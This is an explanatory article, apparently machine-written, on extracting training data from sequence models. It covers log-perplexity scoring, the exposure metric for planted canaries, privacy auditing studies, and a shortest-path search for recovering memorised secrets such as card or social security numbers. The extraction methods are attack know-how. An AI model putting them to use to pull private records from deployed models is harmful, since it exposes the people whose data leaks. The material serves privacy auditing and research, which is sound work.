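# Extracting training data from sequence models by ranking candidates on likelihood

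## How a sequence model scores text, and how the score can reveal training data

A sequence model is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and gives every possible next element a probability. The most familiar kind is the language model, used in chatbots and email autocompletion, but other sequence models work on DNA. Developers train a sequence model on a very large collection of sequences, and the finished model sometimes stores a few of them almost word for word. Training-data extraction means recovering those sequences by querying the model, without access to the collection.

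Much of the later work builds on two papers. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, extracted secrets such as credit card numbers from small text models. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained on web pages. Both teams gathered sequences that might be training data and ranked them by a score computed from the model's probabilities.

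### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A token is the unit that a model reads and predicts. In GPT-2, a token is a word or a piece of a word. *The Secret Sharer* includes models whose tokens are single characters, and Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, attacked Evo 2, whose tokens are single DNA bases. The scoring arithmetic is the same for all of these models.

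Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate the prediction step in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for language usually has tens of thousands of tokens. To write text, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the opening and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

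The software can pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the text differs from run to run. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same opening always leads to the same text, though not necessarily the most probable text. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, no token after A has a probability above 0.3, and C follows B with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a pair with a probability of at most 0.18, while the pair BC has a probability of 0.36. A training sequence can therefore be the most likely continuation and still never appear under greedy decoding.

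Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities in this way is the chain rule of probability:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The rule works for any sequence, whoever wrote it. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can feed in their own sentence, read off the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and multiply these to get the probability of the whole sentence.

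### Log-perplexity and perplexity

A product of many numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so software adds logarithms instead, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise: none if the model gave it probability 1, one bit for a probability of one half, ten bits for one in 1,024. The surprise of a whole sequence is its log-perplexity, which Carlini, Liu and colleagues define as

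$$\text{log-perplexity}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 \Pr(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Every extra token can only add to this total, so it is no use for comparing a sentence with a page. Perplexity takes length out by averaging over the *n* tokens and then undoing the logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{\,\text{log-perplexity}/n}$$

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues write the formula with natural logarithms and the exponential function, which gives the same number.

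If a model gives the five tokens of a sequence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.5, their surprises are 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 bits, and the log-perplexity is the sum, 8 bits. The average is 1.6 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.6, or about 3.0. This is about the same perplexity as if each token were one of three equally likely options. A log-perplexity of 8 bits corresponds to a probability of 1 in 256, so sampling from the model would produce exactly these five tokens about once in 256 attempts.

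Papers use "log-perplexity" and "perplexity" inconsistently. Carlini, Liu and colleagues define log-perplexity as a total, then call the same quantity perplexity. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues use perplexity for the per-token figure, so the "log-perplexities" in their paper are averages. From here on, log-perplexity means the total in bits, and perplexity means the exponentiated per-token figure.

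The choice of measure can change a ranking. Both measures give the same order for candidates with the same number of tokens, but when lengths differ, the total favours short candidates. A two-token fragment with a log-perplexity of 6 bits ranks above the five-token example on the total, although its perplexity is higher, at 8 compared with 3.0. Jurafsky and Martin add that perplexities from two models are hard to compare if the models tokenize text differently. This caution applies to any attack that compares scores from different models.

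### Why training text scores low

Training is designed to raise the probability that the model gives to its training data. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Summed over a document, the loss is the document's log-perplexity, apart from the base of the logarithm. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues point out that the best possible solution to this task, taken literally, is to store which token follows every prefix in the training set.

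Jurafsky and Martin warn that a test sentence that is also in the training data receives an artificially high probability, so the evaluation overstates how good the model is. An attacker can use the same effect to look for training data, because a text that scores far better than its content would justify may have been in the training set.

A low log-perplexity on its own can mean that a text was in the training data, or only that it is easy to predict. Carlini, Liu and colleagues compare "Mary had a little lamb" with "correct horse battery staple", a string of unrelated words. Any decent model of English should give the nursery rhyme the lower log-perplexity, even if only the random words appeared in its training data.

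### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a training sequence when it gives that sequence a much higher probability than it gives comparable sequences that were not in its training data. The cleanest comparison would be between versions of the same model trained with and without the sequence. *SoK*, a survey by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), formally defines memorisation, following the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, as the difference that one training example makes to the model's performance on that example, averaged over many training runs with and without it. Retraining a large model many times to check one sentence is impractical, so researchers usually compare the sentence with similar sentences from outside the training data.

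Extraction is the recovery of a memorised sequence by querying the model. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) stresses that extraction requires more than memorisation. Suppose training raises a passage's probability from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. The model has clearly memorised the passage, but sampling will almost never produce it.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) uses "extraction" when a user sets out to obtain a near-exact copy of training data, and "regurgitation" when the model outputs a near-exact copy whatever the user intended. "Reconstruction" means obtaining the copy from the model by any means. Regurgitation has happened without an attacker, since Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found at least one memorised training example among the 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

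In membership inference, someone already has a sequence and wants to decide whether it was in the training data. The answer is a yes, a no or a score, whereas an extraction attack, as Mao and colleagues put it, must produce the sequence itself. Extraction attacks also use membership inference, because an attacker who has collected many candidates needs a way to tell which of them are training data.

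Membership inference and extraction are nevertheless separate risks. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) traces the difference to two quantities. Membership inference depends on a ratio, how much more probable the sequence is under this model than it would be otherwise. Extraction depends on the absolute probability that the model will output the sequence. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails, a public archive of company correspondence, and plotted both quantities for short fragments. The model was very likely to output some fragments even though training had barely changed their probability. It was still very unlikely to output others after training had raised their probability many times over. A model can therefore pass a membership-inference audit and still output protected text.

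How worrying a memorised string is depends partly on how rare it was in the training data, so Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues defined a measure that accounts for rarity. They call a string extractable if there is some prompt after which it is the model's most likely continuation. Since no one can search all long continuations, they approximate the most likely one with a practical method such as greedy decoding. A string is *k*-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and occurs in at most *k* training documents. For GPT-2, a document is one web page, so a string repeated fifty times on a single page still counts as *k* = 1. A standard software licence that appears on thousands of pages counts only for a very large *k*, and few people would mind a model reciting it. The definition is meant to single out strings such as a private person's phone number that appears on only one page.

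Taken literally, the definition makes every string extractable, because many models will repeat a sentence the user has just typed if told to. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by prompting only with short openings. As *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) explains, some researchers also call a sequence "*k*-extractable" when the model completes it after an opening of *k* tokens. In that term, *k* is the amount of text the attacker must supply, whereas in "*k*-eidetic" it is a number of documents. The two are easy to confuse because a small *k* is the worrying value in both.

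### Memorisation without a gap between training and test loss

For some years, many researchers assumed that large language models memorise little of their training data, and so leak little of it, because they barely overfit. A model overfits when it does markedly better on its training data than on fresh data. Large models train on enormous collections, often passing over them only once or a few times, and end up with nearly the same average loss on training and fresh data. GPT-2 went through its 40 gigabytes of text about twelve times, and its training loss was still only about 10% below its test loss.

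The flaw is that the gap is an average. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million texts that would each take 500 bits to encode if the model had never seen them, and the model memorises a hundred of them so well that they now take 10 bits each. The average over the million drops by 0.049 bits, about one part in ten thousand. No one would notice that on a chart of training loss, but an attacker needs only those hundred texts. Usynin and colleagues likewise object to older work that used the gap to measure memorisation, because an average cannot identify the individual memorised examples. They add that memorisation usually begins before overfitting.

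Carlini, Liu and colleagues showed this in a deliberately small experiment. They added one sentence containing a made-up person's social security number to five megabytes of financial news, and trained a character-level model of about 600,000 parameters on the result. The model was far too small to memorize the news articles, and they stopped training when the loss on held-out text was lowest, before overfitting began. When they typed the sentence through the first two to four digits of the number, the model completed the rest, even under greedy decoding.

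There is also reason to expect a good model to memorise some of its training data. According to Feldman's long-tail theory, which Usynin and colleagues summarise, natural data contain many rare cases. A rare example may be the only one of its kind in the training set, so a model that memorises it will do better on the next similar case. Training cannot distinguish useful rare examples from useless ones, such as somebody's account number, so the model may memorise both.

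By a strict measure, a large modern model appears to store only a small share of its training data. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, 50-token openings from Wikipedia passages. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of 5,000 passages from its training data and about 0.04% of 5,000 passages dated after the training data ended. Even a fraction of a percent of a corpus of trillions of tokens is a lot of text, though the Wikipedia rate may not hold for the rest of the corpus.

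### What the attacker can see

How far an attack can go depends on what the model's owner exposes. In the most restricted case, output-only access, the attacker enters an opening and reads the model's continuation. The attacker can still gather candidates but cannot compute their log-perplexity. A substitute is to submit the same opening many times and look for repeated outputs. Mao and colleagues did this with Evo 2, limiting themselves to its outputs although its weights are public. They drew up to 30 continuations of 5,000 bases from each opening and kept those that came out nearly identical several times, reasoning that a model rarely repeats a long sequence unless its probability is high.

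An attacker who has token probabilities can score candidates directly. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues assumed that an attacker can obtain the probability of any sequence but cannot see the model's weights or internal states. Commercial services offer less access. Liu and colleagues found in a 2026 comparison that Google's Gemini interface and OpenAI's GPT-4 returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Microsoft's Azure version of the OpenAI interface returned them for the top five. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude returned none. If a token in the candidate falls outside a returned list, the attacker learns only that its probability was no higher than the lowest one shown, so the score is incomplete.

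Full access to the weights removes these limits, though the attacker still does not have the training data. They can run the model on their own machines, as often as their computing budget allows and with no filter on the output, and compute exact scores for any text. They can also use signals from inside the network, such as attention activations, the internal numbers that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next prediction. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes an attack that uses GPT-2's attention activations to help rank its continuations.

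| Access | Producing candidates | Ranking candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Prompt the model and collect what it writes | Indirect signs, such as the same text recurring, or a score from some other model |
| Outputs with token probabilities | The same, plus a search that follows the probabilities | The model's own log-perplexity or perplexity, complete or partial |
| Full weights | Any prompt and any decoding rule, with no limit but computing cost | Exact scores for any text, plus internal signals |

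### The attack in outline

Whatever access the attacker has, the attack has two steps. The attacker first produces candidate sequences, then ranks them, hoping that real training sequences will rank near the top. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues describe the second step as membership inference applied to the model's own output. Either step can fail by itself. Even a good ranking can't find a memorised sequence that isn't among the candidates. A poor ranking can place real training sequences below text that is merely fluent or repetitive.

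*The Secret Sharer* assumes that the attacker knows the format of the secret, for example that a sentence in the training data ends in a nine-digit number. The candidates are then a billion numbers of the same form and length. They are easy to compare because, before training, there is no reason to expect one to be more probable than another. If the model scores one number as much more likely than the rest, it may have memorised it. The same property makes it possible to measure memorisation with canaries, which are random secrets that a tester plants in the training data. Searching the candidates is the hard part, since a sixteen-digit number has ten thousand trillion possible values.

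With free text, the attacker has no list of candidates because they don't know what the training data contain. They can instead have the model generate text and treat each output as a candidate, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did with GPT-2. Generating candidates is easy, but ranking them is harder because a nursery rhyme, a software licence and a private address differ greatly in how predictable they are, even without memorisation. The usual remedy is to correct the model's score with a reference score, a second measure of how predictable the text is. An attacker may also have the opening of a particular document and want the rest. Liu and colleagues call this targeted extraction, while untargeted extraction accepts any training text.

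### Why extraction matters

The most obvious harm is that a model can reveal a secret. Companies train some models on private data. Google, for example, trained Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, on the messages of millions of users. Such a model could complete one user's sentence with another user's account number, leaking it without anyone breaking into a system.

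Reproducing data can also do harm when the data is public. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues use the idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should be used in line with the expectations of the setting where someone shared it. One person in GPT-2's training data had published a name, address and phone number on the web as the contact for a software project, and GPT-2 reproduced these details in a setting unrelated to the project.

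The third concern is copyright, where extraction has become evidence in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. One question in these lawsuits is whether a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of it, and courts disagree. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court held that memorising song lyrics in a model counts as reproduction, just as delivering them to a user does. Within days of that ruling, the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images on the ground that a model's weights do not contain or reproduce the works, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens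 the split on AI and copyright*. The Munich case is now pending before the Higher Regional Court, according to a law firm's case record, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

Scholars have not settled the question either. Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in 2024 that a model which has memorised a work is a copy of it under copyright law, even if nobody ever extracts the text. In later work, Cooper and Lemley, who has represented AI companies in several of these suits, predict that American courts will take a functional view and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. They consider that result unsatisfying as policy. If they are right about the courts, liability could depend on how many attempts it takes to extract a passage.

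## Exposure: ranking a planted secret among all its alternatives

The model completed the made-up social security number, showing that it had memorised the number. A developer choosing between two ways of training a model needs a measure that also detects partial memorisation. Carlini and colleagues devised one called exposure, which records how highly the trained model ranks a canary among all the values the canary could have had.

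### Planting and ranking a canary

The tester begins with a format, a fixed phrase with a gap in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine empty places. They fill the gap at random, and the completed sentence is called the canary. They add the canary to the training data, once or many times, and train a test model with the settings planned for the real model, because choices such as batch size affect how much a model memorises.

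The test detects what Carlini and colleagues call unintended memorisation, where a model stores something of no use for its task. They chose random secrets because a model that memorises a common phrase may simply be learning the language.

They tried the method on the small character-level model and the five megabytes of financial news from the social security experiment. After training, they computed the log-perplexity of the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers. The planted number, 281265017, had the lowest, at 14.63 bits. The second lowest, at 18.56 bits, was 281265117, which differs from it in one digit. The difference of 3.93 bits means that the planted number was 2^3.93, or about 15, times as likely under the model. The next few numbers were also slight variants of the planted one.

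The evidence is the planted number's rank, since its score alone would mean little, as with any text. If the model had learned nothing from the canary, the number would have had a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking first.

A planted number can rank first among all its alternatives even if the model doesn't write it out when someone types the phrase. A log-perplexity of 14.63 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 25,000. The model's most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the planted number starts with 2, so greedy decoding goes wrong at the first step. An attacker who can read the probabilities can still recover the number with a cleverer search.

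### From saved guesses to bits

Exposure turns the rank into a measure of how much work the model saves an attacker. Let |R| be the number of values that fit the gap. Without the model, an attacker can only guess at random, and on average needs about half of |R| guesses to hit the right value. With the model, the attacker can try the values in order of log-perplexity, lowest first, and reaches the planted value after exactly as many guesses as its rank. The saving is the ratio of the two:

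$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}|R|}{\text{rank}}$$

Since only the scale of the saving matters, Carlini and colleagues take its base-2 logarithm, which is log₂ |R| − log₂ rank − 1. They then drop the constant 1 to simplify later formulas:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 |R|-\log_2 \text{rank}$$

For nine digits, |R| is a billion and log₂ |R| is about 29.9. The planted number has rank 1, whose logarithm is 0, so its exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum for this format. A canary ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 20 bits, and one ranked 500 millionth has an exposure of about 1 bit. Because of the dropped constant, exposure overstates the logarithm of the reduction in guesses by one bit, so an exposure of 8 means the attacker needs 2⁷, or 128, times fewer guesses.

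The maximum exposure grows with the number of alternatives, from 13.3 bits for a four-digit code to 29.9 for nine digits and 53.2 for sixteen. Carlini and colleagues deliberately kept this scale, reasoning that revealing one secret out of a vast number does more damage than revealing one out of a few dozen. An exposure of 13 therefore indicates total memorisation of a four-digit code but is a weak signal for a sixteen-digit one.

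### Estimating the rank by sampling or with a fitted curve

Scoring every alternative is practical for a small model and a short secret, but not for a large model or a long secret. Carlini and colleagues offer two shortcuts, both based on an equivalent definition of exposure as minus log₂ of the fraction of possible values that score no higher than the canary.

A tester can estimate that fraction by drawing alternatives at random. If 10 out of 1,000 score at least as low as the canary, the fraction is about 1% and the exposure about 6.6 bits. If none does, the tester learns only that the exposure is probably around 10 bits or more. Distinguishing an exposure of 20 bits from one of 30 would take roughly a billion draws, so sampling works poorly for strongly memorised canaries.

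For those, the tester can fit a curve to the scores of the sampled alternatives. Carlini and colleagues used a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with one tail longer than the other. The area under the curve to the left of the canary's score estimates the fraction of values that would score lower, and minus log₂ of that area estimates the exposure. In the nine-digit experiment, the curve closely followed the scores of all billion numbers, and a standard goodness-of-fit test on a million of them found no significant mismatch. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot prove the fit is exact. The estimate also relies on the far end of the tail, where a sample contains hardly any data.

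The fitted exposure can exceed the true maximum, because the area under the curve keeps shrinking as the canary's score falls further below the others, even after the canary ranks first. In the experiments on financial news, some fitted exposures reached 38 bits, although the maximum for a nine-digit secret is 29.9. By the fitted curve, 38 bits means that only one value in about 275 billion would score that low, and there are only a billion values. The excess is useful because it distinguishes a canary that barely ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin.

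### What an exposure figure means

A model that has memorised nothing can still give canaries an exposure above zero. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) calculated that if the ranks were random, the median canary would have an exposure of 1 and a quarter of the canaries would score 2 or more. The mean would be about 1.44, because the logarithm gives extra weight to the few canaries that happen to rank near the top. Jagielski recommends reporting the median because these outliers affect it less.

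He also connects exposure to membership inference. Take as a rule that any value scoring lower than the median canary was in the training data. By construction the rule catches half of the canaries. It also wrongly flags some values that nobody planted, and the share of these is 2 to the power −*E*, where *E* is the median exposure. Differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the model, caps the ratio between these two rates at *e* to the power ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. A measured exposure therefore sets a floor under ε:

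$$\varepsilon \geq \ln\!\left(\frac{0.5}{2^{-E}}\right)=\ln(2)\,(E-1)$$

If each canary appeared once in the training data, a median exposure of 10 bits implies an ε of at least 6.2. If each appeared ten times, the tester must divide this lower bound by ten, giving 0.62, because the differential privacy guarantee covers single records. Jagielski adds that a valid bound also needs a correction for sampling error.

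Exposure measures rank, though it is easy to misread as a probability. A canary with an exposure of 10 outranks all but about one in a thousand of its alternatives, by whatever margin. Carlini and colleagues loosely describe such a canary as one that the model is a thousand times more likely to generate than another random phrase. The nine-digit canary had an exposure of 30 bits but was only 15 times as likely as the runner-up. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) also stress that exposure is a rank and not a chance of recovery.

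### Email, Wikipedia and translation

The largest test in *The Secret Sharer* was on Google's Smart Compose, which had millions of parameters and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Each canary was a phrase of five or seven random words. The tester treated the first two and last two words as known, which left one or three secret words in the middle. With three secret words, the maximum exposure is more than 40 bits. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times and trained on about a billion sequences. Canaries inserted only once or a few times showed no sign of memorisation. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10 bits, far too low for their search to recover the phrase.

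That result is reassuring about Smart Compose but does not carry over to other models. Carlini and colleagues also trained a leading word-level model of the time on WikiText-103, a 500-megabyte extract from English Wikipedia. The canary was eight words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 267,735. Each word contributes about 18 bits, so the maximum exposure is 144. They inserted the canary five times and trained many versions of the model with different settings. The version that predicted fresh text best had memorised the canary well enough for an attacker to extract it. Other versions predicted almost as well but memorised far less, and the correlation between quality and memorisation across all versions was weak (−0.32). A developer can therefore use exposure to choose the model that leaks least from several that predict about equally well.

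The third test used an English–Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs. The canary was the sentence "My social security number is" with a random number, paired with its Vietnamese translation. A translation model normally uses each word it picks as input for the next, so one early mistake would distort the scores of all the words after it. Carlini and colleagues therefore supplied the correct earlier words at every step and added up the surprise of each next word. After a single insertion, the canary was already about a thousand times more likely than chance, and after four the model had completely memorised it.

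Much of the difference between the two models, four insertions against 10,000, may come from the size of their training data. One canary among 100,000 sentence pairs is the same frequency as 10,000 among a billion sequences, and both gave an exposure of about 10. The models, formats and training lengths differ too much to establish a rule from this match, but a later experiment tested the effect of training data size directly. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained language models of one and eight billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, after inserting the same set of texts up to 256 times each. For the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger collection memorised less on nearly every measure.

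### Exposure over the course of training

To see when memorisation happens, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a tenth of the financial news data, with a nine-digit canary near the start and the text in a fixed order, and estimated the canary's exposure after every training step. The exposure jumped each time the model trained on the batch containing the canary, then drifted, mostly downwards, until the next pass over the data. It was 3 after one pass and 8 after three, which is enough to cut the number of guesses an attacker needs more than a hundredfold.

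They then trained on only a twentieth of the data, so that the model would soon overfit. The loss on fresh text fell until the tenth pass and rose afterwards. Exposure climbed steeply until the tenth pass and then declined slightly, even though the model kept fitting its training data more closely. Memorisation had therefore grown only before overfitting set in, and stopping training at the usual point, when loss on fresh text is lowest, would have left the canary at its most exposed.

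Estimated exposure was significantly higher at the tenth pass than at the fortieth, but this decline has little practical meaning because the canary ranked first from the tenth pass onwards. The decline could show up only in the estimate from the fitted curve, which has no upper limit.

Large models train for very few passes over the data, so a secret may not appear again to renew the jump. Wei and colleagues found that texts they inserted only in the first quarter of training had faded from the final model. Texts inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same texts spread over the whole run. A canary's position in the training order can therefore affect the result as much as its content.

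### The objection that canaries are artificial

Random digits and random words look nothing like most of the text that people fear a model will reveal. A canary test could therefore overestimate the risk if models memorise such strings more easily than ordinary text, or underestimate it if they find them harder to learn.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to use canaries far from the normal data for a worst-case estimate, and canaries that resemble it for an average one. They also tested secrets that nobody had planted. The Enron emails contain social security and credit card numbers that employees really sent, so they trained a separate small model on the messages of each employee who had sent at least one. The ten secrets had exposures between 10 and 52 bits, and three were recoverable. Models can evidently memorise secrets that were not planted. However, these secrets were still strings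 of digits, and each model saw only a few megabytes of text, so the test does not show how large models memorise ordinary prose.

Later work on large language models suggests that random canaries often understate memorisation. Developers of models such as Google's PaLM 2 have planted random canaries and reported little memorisation, while researchers who attack finished models keep extracting training data. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, attribute this difference to the choice of data. An extraction attack finds the sequences that the model memorised best, and there is no particular reason to expect a random canary to be among them.

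Panda and colleagues therefore designed canaries that a model should memorize more easily. Each was an ordinary sample of text followed by a one-token secret. The secret was a random token, a token rare in the training data, a token that rarely follows the one before it, or a new token added to the vocabulary and used nowhere else. They fine-tuned ten models on a small data set and counted how many planted canaries they could identify with a simple score while wrongly flagging 1% of the unplanted ones. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, they identified 4.2% of the canaries with random secrets and 49.6% of those with new tokens.

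The advantage varies by model. On Llama-3.2-1B, another small model, random secrets gave 44.2% and new tokens only 28.2%, although tokens chosen because they rarely follow the token before them gave 52.4%. The shares also fell sharply for every model when training covered the whole text, as it does in pretraining, instead of just the secret. On the Qwen model they dropped to 0.8% for random secrets and 13.2% for new tokens. A token that no user could type is also even less natural than a random number. This is acceptable for a developer who wants to know the worst case, but it does not answer the original objection.

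Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that are both natural and easy to detect. They had a language model write emails at a high temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities and makes unlikely words more frequent. The results are odd but still resemble emails. They inserted 3,000 of them into the Enron emails, held back another 3,000 as matched controls, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on the combined data. For comparison, they did the same with random tokens, real Enron messages, filled-in templates of personal details and two earlier canary designs.

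The best canary depended on the attack. For membership inference, the strangest emails gave the strongest signal, while fully random tokens did worse unless they appeared 30 times. For reconstruction, where the attacker supplies 50 tokens and the model must produce the next ten, moderately odd emails worked better than every other kind. This fits the distinction Liu and colleagues drew between the two risks, since training can make a very strange text far more probable but the model may still never write it. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) found that canaries designed for attacks on a model work less well when the owner releases only text that the model generated.

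Wei and colleagues used more natural data, inserting book passages, court cases, chat logs and short biographies. In some tests, they inserted one of each pair of paraphrases, chosen at random, and checked whether the trained model gave it the higher probability, which is an exposure ranking with only two candidates. Once a biography had appeared 16 times, an attacker who knew everything else about the person could almost always infer a missing detail from the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. The models also memorised occupations, email addresses and random identifiers to different degrees, so one kind of canary can't represent all personal data.

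Canaries may also influence one another. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) treats this as a limit on audits that plant many canaries in one training run, and proposes selecting canaries that interfere little with each other. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that measurements for the same canary changed with the surrounding text, the timing and the other canaries present. Wei and colleagues found little interference between the different types of text they inserted, which made up less than 0.1% of the training tokens. The effect may therefore depend on how much of the training data the canaries occupy.

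The most direct answer to the objection that planted secrets are artificial is to test strings that are already in the data. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) observe that web data already contain random strings in known formats, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and hashes (fixed-length codes that software computes from files). They counted 16,989 of them in RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text. Because the rule that produces each kind is public, a tester can generate as many fresh alternatives as needed and rank the real string among them, as with a canary. An Ethereum wallet address has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, so a fresh one will practically never match one in the training data.

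This removes two drawbacks of planting, since the tester can examine a finished model without retraining it and nobody chose the strings with a test in mind. Rossi and colleagues tried the method on the open Pythia and OLMo models, whose training data are public, and identified without false alarms which collections the models had trained on. But a hash is a random string, and how well a model memorizes hashes may be a poor guide to how well it memorizes letters or medical notes.

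## Searching for the likeliest secret without trying every value

A tester who plants a canary knows which value to look up, but an attacker has to find it. If the attacker knows the format, the obvious method is brute force, computing the log-perplexity of every possible value and keeping the value that scores lowest. Carlini and colleagues did this for the billion possible nine-digit numbers in about four hours. A sixteen-digit card number has ten million times as many possible values, and they estimate that scoring them all could take one GPU 4,100 years.

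The search can skip most values, because the model also gives probabilities for incomplete numbers. If the digit 7 has almost no chance of coming first, no number that starts with 7 can be likely, so a single query rules out a tenth of the values. Carlini and colleagues based a search method on this.

### The shortest-path search

The possible secrets form a tree whose root is the known phrase with nothing filled in. If the secret is a number, ten branches lead from the root to the possible first digits, ten more lead from each of those to the possible second digits, and so on until the number is complete. The length of each branch is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the new digit after the digits before it. The lengths of the branches from the root to a complete number add up to its log-perplexity, so the most likely number is at the end of the shortest path.

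Carlini and colleagues adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The algorithm uses a priority queue, a list from which the program always takes the entry with the smallest value.

1. Put the empty string in the queue with length 0.
2. Take out the string with the shortest path.
3. If that string is complete, stop and return it.
4. If not, query the model for the probabilities of the next digit, put the ten longer strings in the queue with their path lengths, and go back to step 2.

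The first complete string to come out of the queue is the most likely one. Every secret not yet reached begins with a string still in the queue, and every queued string has a path at least as long as the one that just came out. Adding digits cannot shorten a path, since total log-perplexity never falls as a string grows. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *Best-First Beam Search*, call this property monotonicity. Perplexity lacks it because a per-token average can fall, so the search must use totals. With a fixed format, this doesn't change the ranking of complete strings, since they all have the same length.

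Take a secret of two digits, each of them 1 or 2. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. After a 1, both digits are equally likely. After a 2, the next digit is 1 with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding ends at 11 or 12, each with a probability of 0.30, while the search finds 21, with a probability of 0.36:

| Step | Taken from the queue (path length in bits) | Added to the queue |
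|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty string (0) | 1 (0.74) and 2 (1.32) |
| 2 | 1 (0.74) | 11 (1.74) and 12 (1.74) |
| 3 | 2 (1.32) | 21 (1.47) and 22 (4.64) |
| 4 | 21 (1.47) | nothing, because the string is complete |

The search also begins with 1, but it turns to 2 at the third step because both paths that continue from 1 are longer than the path to 2.

The search saves almost nothing on a tree this small, since it made three queries to choose among four strings. If the first digit were 1 with probability 0.8, the paths to 11 and 12 would be 1.32 bits long and the path to 2 would be 2.32. The search would then stop without looking at what follows a 2. In a nine-digit problem, each first digit skipped this way removes a hundred million numbers from the search.

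The search needs fewer queries when the secret is more likely, because it never extends a string that is less likely than the secret. Strings of the same length exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most one. If the secret has a probability of 1 in 10,000, at most 10,000 strings of any given length can be as likely, so finding a nine-digit secret takes at most 90,000 queries. If every number were equally likely, the search would have to extend all of the roughly 111 million incomplete strings.

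### Why beam search can miss the secret

Beam search, a common method in machine translation, keeps a fixed number of the likeliest partial strings at each length and discards the others. Greedy decoding is beam search that keeps only one. Meister and colleagues show that beam search and the shortest-path search are versions of a single procedure. The two searches differ in whether the program processes strings in order of length or of score, and in how many it keeps.

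In an earlier version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues searched for the planted nine-digit number with beam search, keeping the 10,000 likeliest strings at each length. The search rarely found the number, even though the complete number was the likeliest of all, because some opening part of it was not among the 10,000 likeliest strings of its length. Once the search discards that part, it cannot recover the number. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses beam search on 50-token passages. If the search keeps k strings at each length, a continuation is certain to survive only if its probability exceeds 1/(k + 1).

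Beam search can miss the likeliest string, but this matters less in translation. Meister and colleagues note that beam search often produces better translations than exact search, because the likeliest output is not always the best translation. An attacker looking for a memorised number wants the likeliest string, so missing it is a failure.

### Batches and the lost guarantee

Nearly all the computing time goes into querying the model. A graphics processor can run a small network on thousands of strings in the time it takes to run it on one, so Carlini and colleagues took many strings from the queue at once and extended them together. This made the search 50 to 500 times faster.

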